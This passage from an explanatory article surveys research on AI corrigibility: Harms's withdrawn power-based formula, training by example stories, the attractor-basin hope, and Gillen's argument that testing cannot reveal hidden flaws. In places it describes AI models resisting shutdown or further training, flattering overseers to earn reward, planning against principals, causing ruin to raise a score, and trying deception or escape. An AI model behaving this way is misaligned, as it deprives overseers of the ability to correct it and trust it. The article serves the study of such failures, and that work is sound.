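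Counting everyone also means that the AI no longer has a principal. An order from its owner matters only as far as following it adds to what people in general can do. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI assists one principal but may not take any action that it expects to lower the group's power in the long run. This rule would stop the AI from locking the colleague out, but it would also forbid the AI to obey a permanent shutdown order whenever it judged that shutting down would leave people with less power.

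## Whether training for corrigibility needs the formula

The formula's failure would do the most damage to a developer who planned to train an AI on it. Harms advised against this in the 2024 post that introduced the formula, writing that it would be "a grave mistake" to put such measures at the heart of training an AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most of what people can). He considered his measures wrong, incomplete, and impossible to compute at scale.

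To estimate the principal's power, a computer has to draw possible values, predict what a person with those values would do, and predict what would follow. With three dishes, this is a few lines of arithmetic. For an AI at work in the world, even a rough estimate takes a lot of computing, because each draw requires a forecast of how a real person would behave if they wanted something else. If each estimate used 1,000 draws, with one forecast for each half of the formula, comparing a million policies would take two billion forecasts. Developers would have to use an approximation, which might have different faults from the formula.

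### Examples in place of an equation

Harms argued that if developers are going to train an approximation anyway, they would do better to have the AI imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behavior. He trusted people to spot subtle faults in a concrete story more than he trusted an approximated equation to give good results. He also thought that explicit measures tend to keep people from noticing better concepts nearby. The formula's failures would not directly affect a developer who followed this advice.

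Potham and Harms include dozens of such stories in the appendix to their paper on foundation models, each with a verdict on whether the agent's behavior is corrigible. They replace "corrigible" with an invented word, "anapartistic", because language models associate "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and long-term planning. In one story, the agent finds the refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the principal. This is corrigible because the principal can still waste the electricity later but can't unspoil the food. In another, the agent buys groceries because a hungry principal would be worse at correcting it. This isn't corrigible because the agent should only have suggested the trip.

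A third story resembles the one about the drug that would have stopped Alice from ordering the wrong dish. The principal gets drunk on Friday nights, which makes them worse at correcting the agent, and the agent has a drug that would end their craving for alcohol. The agent expects that the principal would approve afterward if it gave them the drug without asking, but it offers the drug openly, and the principal refuses. The story shows which action is corrigible without anyone having to decide how much power a change in values is worth.

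But each story gives a verdict on only one case. An agent that asks why it should kick a puppy is judged not corrigible. An agent that hears an order to kill a burglar, warns that killing is irreversible and suggests disabling him instead is judged corrigible, provided it obeys when the principal insists. Both verdicts fit the rule that an agent should point out possible mistakes but not demand reasons. They also fit the rule that it should question orders to harm people but not orders to harm animals. A model trained on these two stories could learn either rule.

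The commenter who had criticized the similarity factor raised this problem with Harms. They feared that a dataset would mix several ideas of what "don't manipulate" means, and that the AI would generalize reasonably only by luck. Harms agreed that developers would have to start with such a mixture. He would choose a small set of familiar tasks, try to list every form that manipulation could take in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. Developers could then gradually relax the passivity. He expected the early system to misunderstand corrigibility in many ways, but to err on the side of caution.

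### Knowing what to aim for

Researchers at MIRI have argued that a precise target helps even when developers train by example. In the passage that Skade quoted to Harms, they compare corrigibility to addition. Someone who knows only that 2 + 7 = 9 and 12 + 4 = 16 would struggle to choose training examples for addition in general, or to test whether a machine had learned it. A machine that adds correctly up to 100 and answers "100" to everything larger would get both of those sums right. Someone who understands addition would think to test it on 60 + 70.

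The MIRI researchers thought developers would have a better chance of training a corrigible model if they knew what they were looking for, though gradient descent, the standard training method, might still never reach that target. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* adds that AIs merely trained to be corrigible are liable to learn "brittle proxies", behaviors that look good in training but differ subtly from what was intended. This matters particularly for corrigibility, which is meant to protect people in situations that the training didn't cover.

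Skade agreed that formal work was important for this reason. Another reader, who thought most people underrated Harms's series, had paid little attention to its mathematics and didn't see why formalism would matter under current ways of building AI. Bayesian Investor took a similar view in 2024 and expected corrigibility to be too complex for a person to fully understand a mathematical version of it. On that view, developers would train an AI to understand the concept and then look for it in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This doesn't fully answer the MIRI researchers, because anyone inspecting the weights would still have to recognize the right concept.

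The formula's history partly supports both sides. Harms's target was precise but wrong, so precision alone isn't enough protection. But because he wrote it down, he could show with a few lines of algebra that it rewarded ruin. If a model had learned the same tendency from examples, and the tests never gave it a chance to cause ruin, its developers would have had no comparable formula to check.

Others have written formal accounts of narrower properties. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to its goals. The definition doesn't require the AI to empower anyone. Hudson is concerned with training itself, since an AI that has partly learned a goal may resist further training that would change it. The paper gives a method for constructing a corrigible version of a goal.

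Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that an AI with five separate scores will behave corrigibly in a version of the off-switch game, in which a person can switch a robot off. The scores are for deference, keeping the switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. Nayebi weights them so that a higher priority always outweighs the lower ones, which means no amount of success at the task makes up for a loss of deference. Harms removed the task from the AI's goals, whereas Nayebi ranks it last. These results show that formal work on corrigibility didn't depend on Harms's formula. A developer would still have to get a trained model to care about the five scores, and to understand "truthfulness" and "low impact" as intended.

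### The attractor basin

When Harms withdrew the formula in November 2025, he kept the plan of making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He still thought it would be wiser not to build such an AI until people are better at alignment, but he considered corrigibility the least bad goal to give one. Besides his 2024 argument about conflicting drives, he pointed out that corrigibility is simpler than human values, so developers have less to convey. He also argued that developers who narrowly miss corrigibility may be able to recover, while a near miss at human values could be catastrophic.

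The last reason depends on a hope that Harms and others call the attractor basin. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued that an AI with only a rough idea of its overseer's preferences would still know that the overseer wants the idea to become more accurate. The AI would therefore help correct itself, so a range of imperfect AIs would move toward the right one, like balls rolling into the same hollow. Harms applied this to corrigibility. For example, if an almost corrigible AI began planning against its principal, another part of its thinking might notice, leave the developers a note and shut the AI down.

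He was already unsure of this hope in 2024, when he wrote in *0. CAST* that almost corrigible AIs might instead become less corrigible as they learn, because corrigibility goes against the drives that most goals produce. He didn't know which tendency would be stronger. In November 2025 he added that the picture of a basin conflates two kinds of distance, since two AIs can be similar in how corrigibly they behave but built very differently.

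Suppose a model behaves corrigibly in 95 of 100 test situations, and small changes to its weights can raise this to 97. If only a different kind of system could reach 100, no series of small changes would get the model there, even though 97 looks close. The developers would have to start again, and their first attempt at the new system might score 60. Harms thought that small changes might be enough, but he considered this a significant extra assumption. His own plan involved larger changes, any of which might push an AI out of the basin.

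Skade replied that developers might not need large changes, because he didn't expect to use corrigibility for very powerful AIs. He wanted to get useful work from systems somewhat beyond the best human minds. He estimated a 10% to 75% chance of achieving corrigibility in an AI 5.5 standard deviations above the human average, a level reached by about one person in 50 million. That estimate assumed a serious effort, much better than the leading companies seemed likely to make. The range was wide because he hadn't thought about it much.

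Skade also thought that continued training could push an AI out of the basin. A smart AI that tells its overseers what they want to hear may earn slightly more reward than a corrigible one, so training could replace corrigibility with flattery. He suggested that developers stop updating the part of the system that judges outcomes before the AI becomes smart enough for this, while letting the rest keep improving. Another participant asked how anyone could tell whether an AI was in the basin at all. Skade suggested, among other things, overseers who understand corrigibility well and tools that translate the AI's internal thoughts, but he conceded that the AI's learned corrigibility might still be brittle.

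### Testing a ship on a lake

Harms's other new doubt concerned testing. An engineer whose engine makes a grinding noise can change parts until the noise stops, but the fault may remain. Engineers usually find out whether it does by putting the engine to work. Finding out that way with a very powerful AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, so developers need a theory of which signs of trouble to look for beforehand. Harms saw little hope of making a corrigible AI without one, because developers would end up improving how safe the system looked.

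Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, had persuaded him on both points. Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) uses the example of a cargo ship. The builders can test it on a lake as often as they like, but it has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake tests will quickly reveal leaks and drag but not what a storm does to rusted bolts, so the builders have to calculate the stresses and strengthen the parts in advance.

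For an AI, the equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped to run ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen compares the flaws that might appear then to human flaws. Someone may have a wish that they never consider until it becomes achievable, or follow habits that please their teachers until they ask whether they agree with them. No early test would catch either, because the behavior wouldn't exist yet.

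Developers who notice a fault usually add examples of the bad behavior to the training data and train against it. The behavior then disappears, whether the training has removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. Gillen expects this process to fix the visible problems quickly and then stop making progress, and he thinks it is nearly certain to fail.

Gillen's confidence depends on how many hidden flaws could survive testing and how likely each one is. If there are 20 possible flaws, each with an independent 10% chance, the chance that an AI has none of them is about 12%. If each has a 1% chance, it is about 82%. Gillen makes his estimate by imagining designs in detail and listing what could go wrong. He admits that this method could overstate the danger, since a creative person can think of many implausible flaws, but he also thinks people tend to overlook unintended mechanisms.

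A commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the AI starts to run into a problem and reports it while it still wants help. The basin would be most useful in this case. Gillen agreed that it could happen but thought most of his examples were closer to all-or-nothing, because a person who realizes that a habit doesn't serve them usually changes their mind at once. The commenter replied that people often take years to break a habit, and that those who lose their religion often do so in stages. Gillen accepted religion as a decent analogy, with the developers as the pastor who tries to catch doubts early, and granted that this sometimes works.

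The exchange weakens the claim that the developers would get no warning, but the warning might not be enough, since they would still have to find the cause and repair it. The reader who saw little use for formalism argued instead that the shortage of feedback is a fault in how people now train and check AI, not in corrigibility as a goal. This reader expected some current methods to generalize well enough for more capable AIs to solve the remaining problems.

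Gillen's argument supports the need for theory, though not for Harms's formula in particular. He wants developers to be able to read an AI's beliefs and desires and to know when it would replace part of its own reasoning. The best outcome he foresees from the current approach is that engineers notice how poorly they can find and fix problems, and push for a pause while they develop systems they understand better.

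### Experiments

Some of these disagreements could be tested even on ordinary models. In 2024 Harms estimated that someone with a suitable dataset could train an existing open model to be corrigible in a weekend, for less than a couple of thousand dollars. He wanted to leave some parts of corrigibility out of the data and see whether the model showed them anyway. For example, a model trained on stories about honesty and obedience but none about shutdown might still stop when told to. He also wanted to compare a model trained only for corrigibility with one trained to be harmless as well.

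Another of his proposed experiments needs no AI. Volunteers would read a short explanation of corrigibility, then compete for a prize by saying what a perfectly corrigible agent would do in various situations. If independent judges disagreed about which answers were best, he would count that as strong evidence against the plan, because it would suggest that corrigibility isn't a single clear idea. The puppy and burglar cases would make good test questions.

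A June 2025 paper by Potham and Harms proposes a larger program but reports no results. They would train models by several methods, repeat the successful methods on models from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and check whether corrigibility persists as size increases. They would then test whether a model puts new instructions ahead of old ones, and finally try to provoke it into deception, escape or resistance to changes in its goals.

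Most training methods don't use the formula. They rely on example conversations, feedback from people or other models, written principles, and direct changes to a model's internals. But one method, which cites Harms's 2024 work, gives an AI a mathematical score for corrigibility and lets it practice with simulated principals. Developers would then use the most successful episodes as training examples for a language model, and learned estimates of the score as an extra reward in other training.

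Potham and Harms published this five months before Harms reported the exploit. If a team had followed the plan with the original formula, the outcome would have depended on the simulation. In a game where the AI could only obey or ignore an order, it would probably have learned to obey. If it could also see the principal's values and burn down the kitchen, the highest-scoring episodes would have been the ones in which a sincere diner lost their dinner. Someone reading those episodes would have noticed the problem, but the learned estimates would have been harder to check because they are only numbers, and a language model could have learned the same preference from them.

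In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded on 19 October 2025, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed from his 2024 proposal, with no benchmarks, training runs or papers testing it in practice. He knew of effectively nobody working on corrigibility full-time, and he asked for collaborators. Heitzig and Potham's locked-door experiment used a related score but didn't test obedience or shutdown.

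Turning the broken formula into an exercise, as one commenter suggested, would also give people practice at the kind of checking the formula didn't get. The commenter had removed most of the answers from a broken alignment plan of their own for the same purpose. They offered the answers to anyone who asked, but said they had no time to grade attempts.
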